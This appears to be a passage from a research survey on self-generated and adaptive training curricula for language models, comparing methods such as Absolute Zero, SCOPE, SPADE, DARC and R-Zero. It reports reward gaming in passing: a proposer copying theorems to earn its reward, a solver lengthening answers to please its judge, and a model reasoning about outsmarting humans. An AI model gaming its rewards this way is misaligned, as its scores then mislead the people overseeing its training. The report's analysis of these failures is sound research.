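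DeepSeek took a version of the model that had not yet had reinforcement learning and trained it only on these synthetic tasks. Its scores rose substantially on three outside benchmarks: τ²-bench, which tests customer service, and MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which test the use of external software tools. Another DeepSeek model, which had reinforcement learning only in search and coding environments, did no better on these benchmarks than the version without reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the benchmarks' environments and tools did not appear in reinforcement learning, but this statement does not cover the earlier training by imitation.

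Variety may not explain the result. DeepSeek's main training collection has 24,667 coding tasks, each with its own executable software project, so coding was the more varied category by number of concrete environments. The synthetic tasks resembled the benchmarks in form, since both require the model to call unfamiliar tools and follow rules. This similarity could explain the result as well as variety could. The search-and-coding model was also a separate release, not a matched run, so other differences in training may have contributed.

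### Varying both at once

An experiment that separates variety from adaptation needs four training runs: few environments with fixed difficulty, few with adaptive difficulty, many with fixed and many with adaptive. Write S for the score in environments kept out of training. Adaptation is then worth

S(few, adaptive) − S(few, fixed)

with few environments, and

S(many, adaptive) − S(many, fixed)

with many. Suppose the four scores, in the order listed above, were 20, 24, 30 and 34. Variety would add 10 points and adaptation 4, and neither would depend on the other. If the last score were 42 instead, adaptation would be worth 4 points with few environments and 12 with many, so a developer with a broad collection would have much more reason to adapt the difficulty.

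Adaptation could help more when there are many environments, because no single fixed range suits all of them, as Zeng and colleagues found. But it could also help less, because an adaptive rule has to measure the model's success separately in each environment, and a larger collection leaves fewer attempts for each measurement.

SCALER's design shows how this second problem arises. At each step, it adjusts an environment's difficulty d by

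d ← clip(d + β(acc − τ), 0, D)

where acc is the model's success rate there, τ the target rate, β the size of the adjustment and D the highest level. The function "clip" keeps d between 0 and D. Each step has room for only 64 problems. If the system drew from all 2,739 environments at random, each would come up about once every 43 steps, by which time the model might have changed considerably. SCALER instead practises in 64 environments at a time and replaces any whose difficulty has stopped rising over the last ten steps. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse when Xu and colleagues turned off this replacement and drew from every environment at random. It also did worse when they kept the replacement but chose difficulty levels at random. Both parts of the system therefore help, but they removed one at a time from the full system and did not repeat the difficulty test with a small collection.

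If multiplication counts as the small collection and the 256 environments as the large one, Zeng and colleagues have published all four kinds of run for their 7-billion-parameter model, all tested on the same held-out test. But the runs come from separate experiments, and Zeng and colleagues did not analyse them together.

| Comparison | Higher held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Multiplication only: adaptive or fixed difficulty | Adaptive |
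| 256 environments: adaptive or fixed difficulty | Adaptive |
| Adaptive difficulty: 256 environments or multiplication only | 256 environments |
| 256 environments at fixed difficulty, or multiplication only at adaptive difficulty | Not compared |

Only the last comparison would rank variety against adaptation. But the fixed range used with the 256 environments is too wide, which would bias the result against variety, and multiplication is only one of many possible small collections. None of the studies discussed here set out to run the full two-by-two experiment. A convincing version would give each environment a well-chosen fixed range, repeat the small-collection runs with several different sets of environments, and use the same number of attempts in every run.

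## What is learned when the model's own outputs shape its next tasks?

A language model can improve on benchmarks that people wrote by practising on tasks it wrote itself. In one set of experiments, the gains matched those from training on about 9,000 curated tasks. The tasks may not need to keep changing as the model improves, because a system that writes all its questions before the main training does about as well as most systems that keep adapting them.

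### How the loop works

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a good early example. It uses a single model to both propose and solve tasks based on short Python programs. Each task consists of a program, an input, and the resulting output. One of the three is hidden from the solver, which gives three types of task.

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
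| Deduction | The program and the input | The output |
| Abduction | The program and the output | An input that produces that output |
| Induction | Several inputs with their outputs, and a short description | The program |

For deduction and abduction, one pass through the loop has five steps.

1. The proposer reads a few past tasks from a pool, along with an instruction to write something different. It then writes a program and an input.
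2. Python runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. For the rest, Python's output completes the task.
3. The solver attempts the task, and Python checks its answer. In abduction, any input that produces the right output counts as correct.
4. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeds, and the solver earns one for correct answers. The training algorithm updates the shared weights using both.
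5. The task joins the pool, whatever reward it earned, and can serve as an example for later proposals.

For induction, the proposer takes a program from the pool and writes new inputs and a description. The solver gets half of the examples and must write a program that also works on the other half, so a program that only lists the given answers will fail.

The task pool began with one program, which returns its input unchanged, and the model wrote the other starting tasks. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that starting tasks matter because they set early formats that the loop then amplifies.

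In Zeng and colleagues' adaptive environments, the sorting generator produces only sorting problems, however well the model does. Zhao and colleagues fixed the programming language, the three task types, the checks and the rewards, but let the model decide what the programs would do. Its programs ranged from manipulating text to calculating the area of a triangle. This allows far more variety, but Python can verify only that an answer is correct, not that the task is worth learning.

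### What the proposer is paid for

The proposer's reward has to steer it towards useful tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, points out that rewarding only the solver's failures leads to unsolvable noise, while rewarding only its successes leads to trivial tasks. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, Zhao and colleagues give the proposer

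r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s is 0 or 1

With eight attempts per task, the reward is 0.875 for a task the solver gets right once, 0.5 for one it gets right four times, and 0.125 for one it gets right seven times. The reward is zero if the solver always or never solves the task.

The formula seems to favour tasks that the solver can barely do, but those often look unsolvable in a small number of attempts. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes n independent attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

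(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this is 0.07 when p is 1 percent, 0.65 when p is 26 percent, and 0.50 when p is 50 percent. It peaks at 26 percent, so the proposer does best with tasks the solver gets right about one time in four. These are harder than tasks at the 50 percent target in Guo and colleagues' GenEnv.

Invalid proposals earn a penalty, so the proposer also learns to write tasks that pass the checks. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which uses a similar loop for long agent tasks, the share of proposals that passed the filter rose from roughly 45 to 80 percent. That filter checks the form of a task, so the rise doesn't show whether the tasks became more useful.

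### From code to mathematics

Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one general and one specialised in coding. All the training tasks involved Python, but average scores on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.9 points for the general model and 15.2 for the coding model. Six other models, which had trained on human-written coding problems, gained only 0.65 points on average.

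That comparison exaggerates the advantage of self-written tasks. Four of the six other models started from a version of Qwen2.5 that already scored 37.0 in mathematics, close to the 38.4 that Zhao and colleagues' general model reached after training. The fairest comparison is with the two that started from the same coding model. They gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, while the one trained on self-written tasks gained 15.2. The difference is still large, and in May 2025 it was a striking sign that self-written tasks could teach something general.

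*CompassPlay* later reran Zhao and colleagues' method as a baseline, with the same coding model and three random seeds, and found less transfer. On the four mathematics benchmarks that both studies used, the average gain was about 6.5 points in the rerun and 17.9 in the original. The rerun's figures are averages over 11 checkpoints from late in training, so they depend less on any single good checkpoint.

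The gains here also depended on the starting model. Larger coding models gained more, averaging about 6 points across code and mathematics with 3 billion parameters, 10 with 7 billion and 13 with 14 billion. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-written mathematics problems. The Llama model also sometimes produced worrying reasoning about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", but Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the self-written tasks caused it.

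Variety helped as well. With only deduction tasks, the general model's mathematics score reached 32.0, compared with 38.4 with all three types.

### Tasks with no single right answer

Because Python can't grade an essay or a research summary, *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses documents instead. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material, and writes a task such as a long question or a planning problem. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the article and writes criteria for a good answer. The solver never sees the article, so it has to search for the information. The judge then grades the answer against each criterion.

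The proposer and solver are separate models that take turns training over three rounds. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver meets half of the criteria and falls evenly to zero when it meets none or all of them. Before the solver trains, a filter removes tasks on which its average score is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

Kwan and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO training on about 9,000 curated prompts. The table gives average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks and seven short-answer ones.

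| Model | Open-ended: before | Curated prompts | SCOPE | Short-answer: before | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 45.9 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 54.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

SCOPE's largest gains over the starting models were 10.4 points on open-ended tasks and 13.8 on short questions. On open-ended tasks, it did about as well as training on the curated prompts, scoring between 0.5 points lower and 1.6 points higher. This is impressive because stronger models wrote the grading criteria for the curated prompts, whereas SCOPE used only copies of the model it was training.

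Models trained with SCOPE improved on short-answer benchmarks without training on short questions. This is less surprising given that SCOPE's tasks came from Wikipedia, as do several of the benchmarks, including HotpotQA. Some of the gain also came from learning to search in the required format, which the models did in the first round.

To see what the solver learned after that, Kwan and colleagues combined searches by the solver from one round with answers written by the solver from another. On HotpotQA, whose questions require linking several facts, replacing the first round's searches with the third's added 3.6 points, and replacing the answer-writing added 0.9. On simpler factual questions, the searches added 0.6 points and the answer-writing 2.7. The solver had therefore improved at both, and which improvement mattered more depended on the task.

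The judge's weaknesses also shaped what the solver learned. Without a penalty on long answers, the solver wrote longer and longer ones because the judge tended to prefer them. By the third round, Qwen3-8B's open-ended average had fallen to 32.8, below its starting score of 37.7.

A frozen judge may also limit how far the solver can improve. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge along with the other two models. The judge's own scores can't serve as its training labels, so it learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how a model produced it. For example, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task ranks above an answer written in one go. J-Zero scored 4.2 points higher than the baselines on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on tasks without them. It also kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the baselines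 got worse after two. However, its judge began as an existing reward model, so some of its standards came from outside the loop.

### Does the task writer have to keep learning?

SCOPE includes one of the most direct tests of whether tasks need to change with the model. Kwan and colleagues compared a proposer that kept learning with one they froze after the first round. Both kept writing new tasks for the solver. Over the next two rounds, Qwen3-8B's open-ended average rose from 39.7 to 43.1 with the proposer that kept learning, but only to 40.5 with the frozen one.

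The solver's average score on its training tasks helps explain the difference. It stayed near 0.5 when the proposer kept learning but reached 0.71 when the proposer was frozen, because the tasks became too easy. This is good evidence that matching difficulty to the learner improves scores on outside benchmarks. But the frozen proposer had trained only against the weakest version of the solver. A proposer frozen after learning to write harder tasks might have done better, just as a well-chosen fixed range might do better in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) also reports limited gains with a frozen proposer, and losses on some questions that require several searches.

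When proposer and solver share weights, training the proposer seems to matter less. In *Absolute Zero*, training only the solver reduced the general model's overall average from 46.8 to 45.4. In *CompassPlay*'s rerun, it reduced the coding average from 56.9 to 55.0 but left mathematics at about 48. The proposer still changed in these runs because training the solver altered their shared weights. The results therefore show that the proposer's reward adds little, but they don't show whether a frozen proposer would do just as well.

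### Rewarding usefulness instead of difficulty

*CompassPlay* replaces the difficulty reward with one for matching the training slope g to g_ref, the slope for a set of reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(g, g_ref) = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ · ‖g_ref‖)

Dividing by the lengths of the two slopes keeps a task from earning a high reward just because its slope is steep. The reward applies only to tasks that the solver gets right on some but not all attempts.

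With Python tasks, this gave an average coding score of 58.4, compared with 56.9 under Zhao and colleagues' difficulty reward, and an average mathematics score of 50.4, compared with 47.7. All the training tasks were about code, so mathematics was outside the training domain. But the reference set consisted of 32 mathematics problems, so the reward was designed to favour coding tasks that would help with mathematics. In that sense, the mathematics gain reflects this targeting more than spontaneous transfer.

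The mathematics gain of 2.65 points is also uncertain, because the three CompassPlay runs had a standard deviation of 2.87. Calculating the slopes takes extra computing, and when both methods had used the same number of GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by about 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

A second experiment shows how easily a proposer can exploit such a reward. The proposer wrote new theorems based on one the solver had already proved, and the reference slope came from that proof. The easiest way to match the slope was to copy the theorem. By the 75th round, 96 percent of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept the share of near-copies below 0.5 percent later in training. The revised method matched the difficulty reward's final total of proved theorems with 40 percent less computing. After the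 same number of rounds, it had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward, though each method was run only once.

### Remembering past environments

In *Absolute Zero*, showing the proposer past tasks improved results more than training it did. Without the past tasks, the overall average fell from 46.8 to 43.8. Newer systems keep more informative records.

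In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have one model write entire environments as Python programs, including the rules for what each action does and how to score it. Before writing, the model reads a passage from a collection of 15,000 documents and some past environments with the most left to learn from. Huang and colleagues' EnvHarness instead keeps existing environments and verifiers.

For each environment e, the designer also writes a hint h. Its reward depends partly on how much the hint helps:

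r = R(e with h) − R(e)

where R is the solver's average reward. In one case, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, giving 0.35. The difference is close to zero if the solver succeeds without the hint or fails even with it. This is the same idea as regret in Dennis and colleagues' maze-builder, except that the solver with a hint takes the place of the second agent. In practice, this measure has a weight of 0.4, and a reward for keeping the solver's success rate between 40 and 60 percent has a weight of 0.6.

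The table gives a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and puzzles.

| Training environments | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.2 |
| Fixed set written beforehand by the same model | 51.4 |
| Fixed set written beforehand by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Zeng and colleagues' environments | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without past environments | 53.2 |
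| SPADE without documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without past environments or designer training | 40.5 |

Liu and colleagues describe Zeng and colleagues' environments as fixed but ran them with their original adaptive difficulty settings, so the result compares self-generated environments with adaptive ones. SPADE led by 5.3 points for this model but by only 1.6 and 1.7 points for two smaller ones. On the two competition-mathematics tests, Zeng and colleagues' environments did better for both smaller models.

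SPADE's gains were also uneven. The 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.0 to 63.3 on generated mathematics puzzles, which resemble the training games, but improved by only about one point on competition mathematics. Its 5.4-point gain in graduate-level science is better evidence of broad transfer than the gain on puzzles.

Without its record of past environments, SPADE gained 3.0 points instead of 8.1, which was no better than the fixed set from GPT-5.5. That comparison is hard to interpret, because GPT-5.5 is a stronger writer and nobody tested a fixed set written using a similar record. The benefit of training the designer is clearer. When neither version had a record, the average score was 53.2 with designer training and 40.5 without it, which was 9.7 points lower than the model scored before training.

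Training made the environments better practice. Over one run, the share of physics environments that revealed the relevant formula at the start fell from 25 to 5 percent. Documents kept the subjects varied. Without them, the designer once wrote the same maze task 41 times in a row. Training on two categories of skill instead of six cut the average score from 58.3 to 53.7.

### Remembering mistakes

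A record of environments shows the designer what was hard, but not why the solver failed. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiagEvo, a system that records the causes of errors. DiagEvo has no program to supply correct answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer to a question as correct. After each round, a separate language model compares a failed attempt with one that reached the common answer and describes the first important difference in their reasoning.

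In one case, the solver had to find x in

log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3

Both attempts derived x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one checked the condition x > 5, which rules out the smaller value. DiagEvo recorded the cause as failing to check conditions after algebraic steps. The proposer then wrote new questions that required such checks. On these questions, the share of the solver's answers matching the most common answer rose from 48.2 to 75.0 percent. This passed the 70 percent threshold, so DiagEvo marked the cause as mastered and stopped targeting it directly.

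Not every question targets a known mistake. The share of questions that the proposer writes freely is

1 / (1 + z/k)

where z is the number of recorded failures from unresolved causes, relative to the number after the first round, and k is a constant. As the solver masters more causes, z falls and the proposer explores more.

With this system, Qwen3-8B's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 63.4 to 72.3. Without targeting of past mistakes, it reached 69.5, so targeting added 2.8 of the 8.9 points. Using only targeted questions gave 70.1, which suggests that the solver also benefits from new kinds of question. Freezing the proposer lowered the average by 3.8 points, more than removing the targeting did. The solver trained only on mathematics, but its average on four tests of general reasoning rose from 33.2 to 38.8, and targeting accounted for 1.6 of those 5.6 points.

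The record also delayed when training stopped helping. The mathematics average peaked in the fifth round with the record and in the third without it, then declined in both cases. Wei and colleagues checked the accuracy of the solvers' most common answers on 200 questions. Without the record, accuracy fell from 83 percent after the first round to 65 percent after the fifth. With it, accuracy after the fifth round was 72 percent.

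The model that diagnoses errors is trained separately, so it brings in some outside knowledge. But replacing the smallest version, which has 4 billion parameters, with one of 235 billion raised the mathematics score by only about a point, so using a more capable model for diagnosis isn't the main source of the gain.

### Writing the curriculum in advance

Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, argue that training proposer and solver together is inherently unstable. Suppose that a solver of ability φ succeeds on a question of difficulty τ with probability

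1 / (1 + e^−(φ − τ))

and that the proposer aims for 50 percent. If φ is 5.0 and the proposer's questions have a difficulty of 5.2, the solver succeeds 45 percent of the time, so the proposer learns to write easier questions. But if the solver then improves to 5.5, it would succeed 57 percent of the time on the original questions, so the proposer should have made them harder.

The proposer adjusts difficulty in the wrong direction only when the questions fall between the solver's old and new ability, not when they are much too easy or much too hard. Fan and colleagues found erratic difficulty when they reran R-Zero, an earlier system that generates its own tasks and also tends to lose diversity. Its fourth proposer wrote easier questions than its third, and its fifth wrote harder ones again. However, SCOPE's training scores stayed close to 0.5 over three rounds, so the problem isn't inevitable.

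DARC avoids a moving target by training the proposer first, against a fixed solver. The proposer learns to write questions from documents at three difficulty levels, which the fixed solver should get right 80, 50 and 20 percent of the time. It then stops learning and writes the whole question set. The solver trains on the easy questions first, then the medium and hard ones. A copy of the solver that can read the source documents provides the answers by majority vote. Because the questions are all written before the solver trains, its environment is static, even though a copy of the same starting model wrote them.

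On nine benchmarks, DARC raised Qwen3-8B's average from 49.9 to 56.3, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 52.8 for Absolute Zero. This matched a model trained on about 230,000 human-annotated examples, which averaged 56.0. R-Zero and Absolute Zero don't use documents, so the best comparison is with SPICE, which uses the same documents but keeps updating the proposer. DARC's average was 2.0 to 2.4 points higher than SPICE's for all three starting models. Part of this lead came from better answers, because the copy that supplied them could read the documents. When it couldn't, the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell by about 1.2 points, leaving it less than a point ahead of SPICE.

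The questions didn't have to match the solver closely either. When Fan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on questions written for the 4-billion-parameter one, it scored 70.9 in mathematics and 37.5 in general reasoning, compared with 71.1 and 37.8 when they used questions written for its own size. DiagEvo later reached an overall average of 57.4 with the same 8-billion-parameter model, 1.1 points higher than DARC, but it also used a separate model to diagnose errors.

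## Why do some self-generated curricula stall or collapse?

Scores often rise for a few rounds of self-generated training and then fall back. In one experiment, described below, a model gained 6.5 points in mathematics over three rounds and lost 6.2 of them in the next two. This can happen because faulty tasks enter the training pool, the tasks become too similar, or new tasks contain only what the model has already learned. Faulty tasks do the most damage because they can destroy abilities the model had before training.

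### Bad tasks in the training pool

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether stability depends more on which tasks enter the pool or on how the system rewards attempts at them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in a loop like Absolute Zero's, using only deduction tasks, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output.

They varied three parts of the loop. The first was the data gate. When on, it admits only tasks whose program gives the same output on two runs, as in Absolute Zero. When off, it admits any task in a readable format. The second was the solver's reward, which depended either on matching Python's output or on agreement, the share of the solver's 16 attempts at a task that gave the same answer. The third was the proposer's reward, which rises as the solver fails more often. The system judged failure against either Python's output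 or the output the proposer had claimed.

The table gives the accuracy of the seven combinations they ran. The last column is for a simpler twin task, explained below.

| Data gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python task | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True outputs | True outputs | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True outputs | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed outputs | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
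| Off | True outputs | True outputs | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed outputs | True outputs | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True outputs | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed outputs | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

On the Python task, every run with the gate learned, while every run without it lost nearly all the ability the model had started with. The choice of reward mattered much less. With the gate on, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself finished within four points of one whose answers were checked against Python. The gated runs also improved at two tasks they weren't trained on, working out a program's input from its output and writing programs, while the ungated runs collapsed on both.

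The agreement reward fails because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts give one answer and the other four give another. Each of the 12 gets a reward of 0.75 and each of the four gets 0.25, so GRPO makes the majority answer more likely whether or not it is right. Once all 16 agree, the reward can no longer correct a shared mistake. Pu and colleagues argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, so bad tasks earn more reward than good ones. In both ungated runs with this reward, the gap between the reward and true accuracy reached about 1.0, the largest possible, within roughly 200 steps.

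Solvers whose answers were checked against Python's output collapsed for a different reason. Without the gate, the pool filled with programs whose output depends on random ordering, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. Such a program can produce several outputs, but only one is recorded as correct, so a reward for matching it is close to noise.

The twin task separates these two explanations. It uses a small invented language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression takes two whole numbers and returns exactly one, so no task can be ambiguous. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement still collapsed, but solvers checked against true answers stayed near their starting score. Rewarding agreement is therefore unsafe even on clear tasks, while checking against reference answers fails only when those answers are unreliable.

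Pu and colleagues call the gate redundant for solvers checked against true answers in this language. That may be too strong, since these solvers scored 0.50 and 0.58 without the gate and 0.61 with it. But the test had only 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04, and the results can't show whether the gate still helped the solvers learn.

Their most surprising result is that giving the proposer access to true outputs sped up the collapse when the solver was rewarded for agreement. On the Python task, scores fell to near zero with or without this access, but they fell in fewer steps with it. They suggest that a proposer with access writes cleaner programs, so the solver's attempts agree sooner, and the solver's reward depends only on agreement. This is plausible, but it fits awkwardly with the claim that ambiguous tasks are the easiest to agree on. On the twin task,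 the solver also finished with a higher score when the proposer had access, 0.38 against 0.18. The speed-up may therefore be specific to the Python task, though on neither task did access for the proposer make up for a solver reward that didn't depend on correctness.

### A small leak in the gate

A gate may let some bad tasks through. Pu and colleagues tested this in the version where neither reward used true outputs, by admitting a fixed share of the tasks that failed the check. Admitting 5 percent of these tasks raised the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44. Validation accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the problem. Validation accuracy was 0.651 when 20 percent were admitted and 0.004 when 40 percent were.

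A broader validation score, which averaged the training task with easier and less closely related ones, showed the damage even later. With a 40 percent leak, it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the model had by then lost the skill it was practising.

Fixed task sets seem to tolerate noise better. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a verifier that was wrong up to 15 percent of the time still gave most of the benefit of a perfect one. They also cite a proof that, on a fixed set, training starts to make a model worse only when

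J = (share of good cases accepted) − (share of bad cases accepted)

falls below zero. A gate that accepts every good task and 40 percent of bad ones has a J of 0.6, yet the model collapsed. The comparison is loose, because that proof concerns errors in scoring answers and not in admitting tasks. But self-generated environments are likely to be more fragile, because a bad task also influences which tasks the proposer writes next.

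Loosening the gate later in training didn't help either. A run that kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5 percent of failed tasks had an accuracy of 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict and 0.668 for one that admitted 5 percent throughout. The proposed mechanism doesn't explain why admitting failed tasks only later should do more harm, so results at this rate may vary a lot between runs.

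The strict gate needs almost no human input. The Python loop started from 32 tasks, and checking a new one takes two short program runs. The gate's main limitation is that it requires a program that can detect bad tasks.

### When no program can check the tasks

R-Zero, the self-generated system that Fan and colleagues found to produce erratic difficulty, has no such program. Its proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, and its solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p̂ is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer's reward is

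r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½| − (a penalty for repetition)

The first part of the formula is largest when half the attempts agree. But attempts can disagree because a question is hard or because it makes no sense, and the formula rewards both kinds of question.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, checked the proposer's answers in a slightly modified version of R-Zero by having GPT-4.1 mini answer the same questions. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of the proposer's answers that matched GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 81 percent in the first round to 46 percent in the second and 38 percent in the fifth. One question asked how much of $50 is left after buying a $10 ice cream. The proposer's answer was 50, while all ten of the solver's attempts gave 40.

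In this version, the solver earns a reward for matching the proposer's answer, so a wrong answer that gets through the difficulty filter trains the solver to make a mistake. Dineen and colleagues also report that the proposer earned the maximum reward for questions like the ice-cream one. That doesn't fit their published formula, which gives no reward for a question with unanimous answers.

An outside model can filter the generated questions, but a strict filter discards most of them. When Dineen and colleagues kept only the fifth-round questions whose answers GPT-5 mini independently reproduced, between 20 and 31 percent remained. This method needs no human labelling, but it depends on a stronger model, which many self-generated curricula are meant to avoid.

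### Questions that become too alike

A model can learn little from valid tasks if they repeat one another. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tracked the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions. The diversity score fell from 35 to below 20 within the first 50 training steps. It rose again later, but only as the questions became much longer, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. The questions also became harder for a fixed model to answer, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to the added length.

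Their remedy, R-Few, gives the proposer up to five human-written examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on a mixture of these examples and generated questions, chosen from the middle of the difficulty range. The examples come from a web-based collection of 232,000 questions, of which R-Few uses 1 or 5 percent.

| Training | Human examples | Average score, 4B model | Average score, 8B model |
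|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1 percent | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5 percent | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Full human collection | about 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With R-Few, question length and diversity stayed stable, and the larger model matched one trained on 20 times as many human examples. But Yu and colleagues didn't train a solver on the 11,600 examples alone, so some of the gain may come from practising on human questions rather than better generated ones. Documents may also be a cheaper source of variety than labelled examples. DARC, which writes its questions from documents, did almost as well as R-Few with the same 8-billion-parameter model.

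The human examples also affect what the model learns. When Yu and colleagues drew them from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject. This gives developers some control over the curriculum, but suggests that a few thousand examples from one field won't produce equally broad gains.

R-Zero penalises repetition, but its questions still become less varied. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) attribute this to two gaps in the penalty. It compares a question only with others in the same batch, so the proposer can reuse questions from earlier rounds. It also compares wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels even if both need the same equations. When they had GPT-4o judge whether new questions were equivalent to earlier ones, the share judged to be duplicates rose from 71 to 84 percent over R-Zero's training.

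In this experiment, R-Zero raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, but the average fell back to 42.9 by the fifth. The 8-billion-parameter model also peaked early, but then declined by only one to two points.

R-Diverse closes both gaps. A coding model first turns each question into a short program with the names and story removed. A second model turns the program into a list of numbers, so that similar methods of solution get similar lists. R-Diverse keeps the lists from all earlier rounds and subtracts from the proposer's reward

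½ · max(0, s_max − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, s_mean − 0.25)

where s_max is the new question's similarity to its closest predecessor and s_mean its average similarity to all of them. The first term discourages copying a particular question, and the second discourages returning to a crowded topic. The solver also reviews old questions, which make up 30 percent of its training data.

With R-Diverse, the smaller model kept improving for five rounds and reached a score of 52.6. Removing the memory of earlier rounds lowered the score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1. R-Diverse led R-Zero by only 1.6 points after three rounds, so most of its advantage came from continuing to improve after that. Its final lead over R-Zero's three-round score was 3.5 points in mathematics but averaged only 1.5 on three tests of general reasoning.

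R-Diverse needs no human examples, but it needs the two extra models. It reduced repetition only modestly. GPT-4o still judged 53 percent of its new questions to be duplicates in the final round, down from 59 percent.

Dineen and colleagues propose a simpler method, vocabulary dropout. For each batch, it blocks a random 15 or 25 percent of the proposer's vocabulary, excluding tokens needed for formatting. Because the blocked set keeps changing, the proposer can't rely on a fixed template. In one pair of published examples, both versions of the proposer wrote about Sarah baking cookies. The ordinary version asked how many batches she needs for 60 cookies if one batch makes 60. The version with dropout asked how many granola bars were left after taking half of 120 items and then four-fifths of the remainder.

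Dineen and colleagues also found that the variety of meanings in ordinary R-Zero's questions fell between the first and second rounds and settled at a low level. A standard measure of overlapping wording showed no change, so developers who rely on wording alone could miss the problem. A remedy that starts after the first round may come too late.

The effect on the solver depended on model size. For the 8-billion-parameter model, blocking 25 percent of tokens raised the average on six mathematics tests from 39.4 to 43.8. The ordinary loop had added only 0.5 points to the starting model's 38.9. For the 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 15 percent raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25 percent lowered it to 36.5. Dropout also lowered the score by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver.

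Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. Compared with ordinary R-Zero, the larger model scored 10.1 points higher on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 5.0 points higher on medical exam questions. It scored 4.5 points lower on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Dropout needs no human input and almost no computing, but it makes the proposer less accurate. In the fifth round, 32 percent of the larger proposer's answers were right, compared with 38 percent without dropout. However, far more of its questions fell in the difficulty range used for training, so about twice as many had both a correct answer and a suitable difficulty.

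Dineen and colleagues then trained fresh 4-billion-parameter models on the questions that passed GPT-5 mini's check. On the six tests used in the main experiment, the published scores average 42.0 for the dropout questions and 39.6 for the ordinary ones, compared with 39.3 for the best 4-billion-parameter model trained in the live loop. The fresh models benefited from the larger proposer and the outside check, but their scores are further evidence that a self-written curriculum can be useful as a fixed set. It may even work better that way if someone removes the wrong answers first.

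### Nothing left to learn

A loop can also keep producing valid tasks after the model has learned what they have to teach. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, describe this in terms of compression. Imagine choosing the model P that gives the shortest total description of some training data X:

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

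The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the information needed to record what the model fails to predict. The length of the best model within a fixed limit on size and computing measures the reusable structure that a learner under the same limit can extract. Random digits score low because they have no structure to store, and endless copies of one easy sum score low because they have very little.

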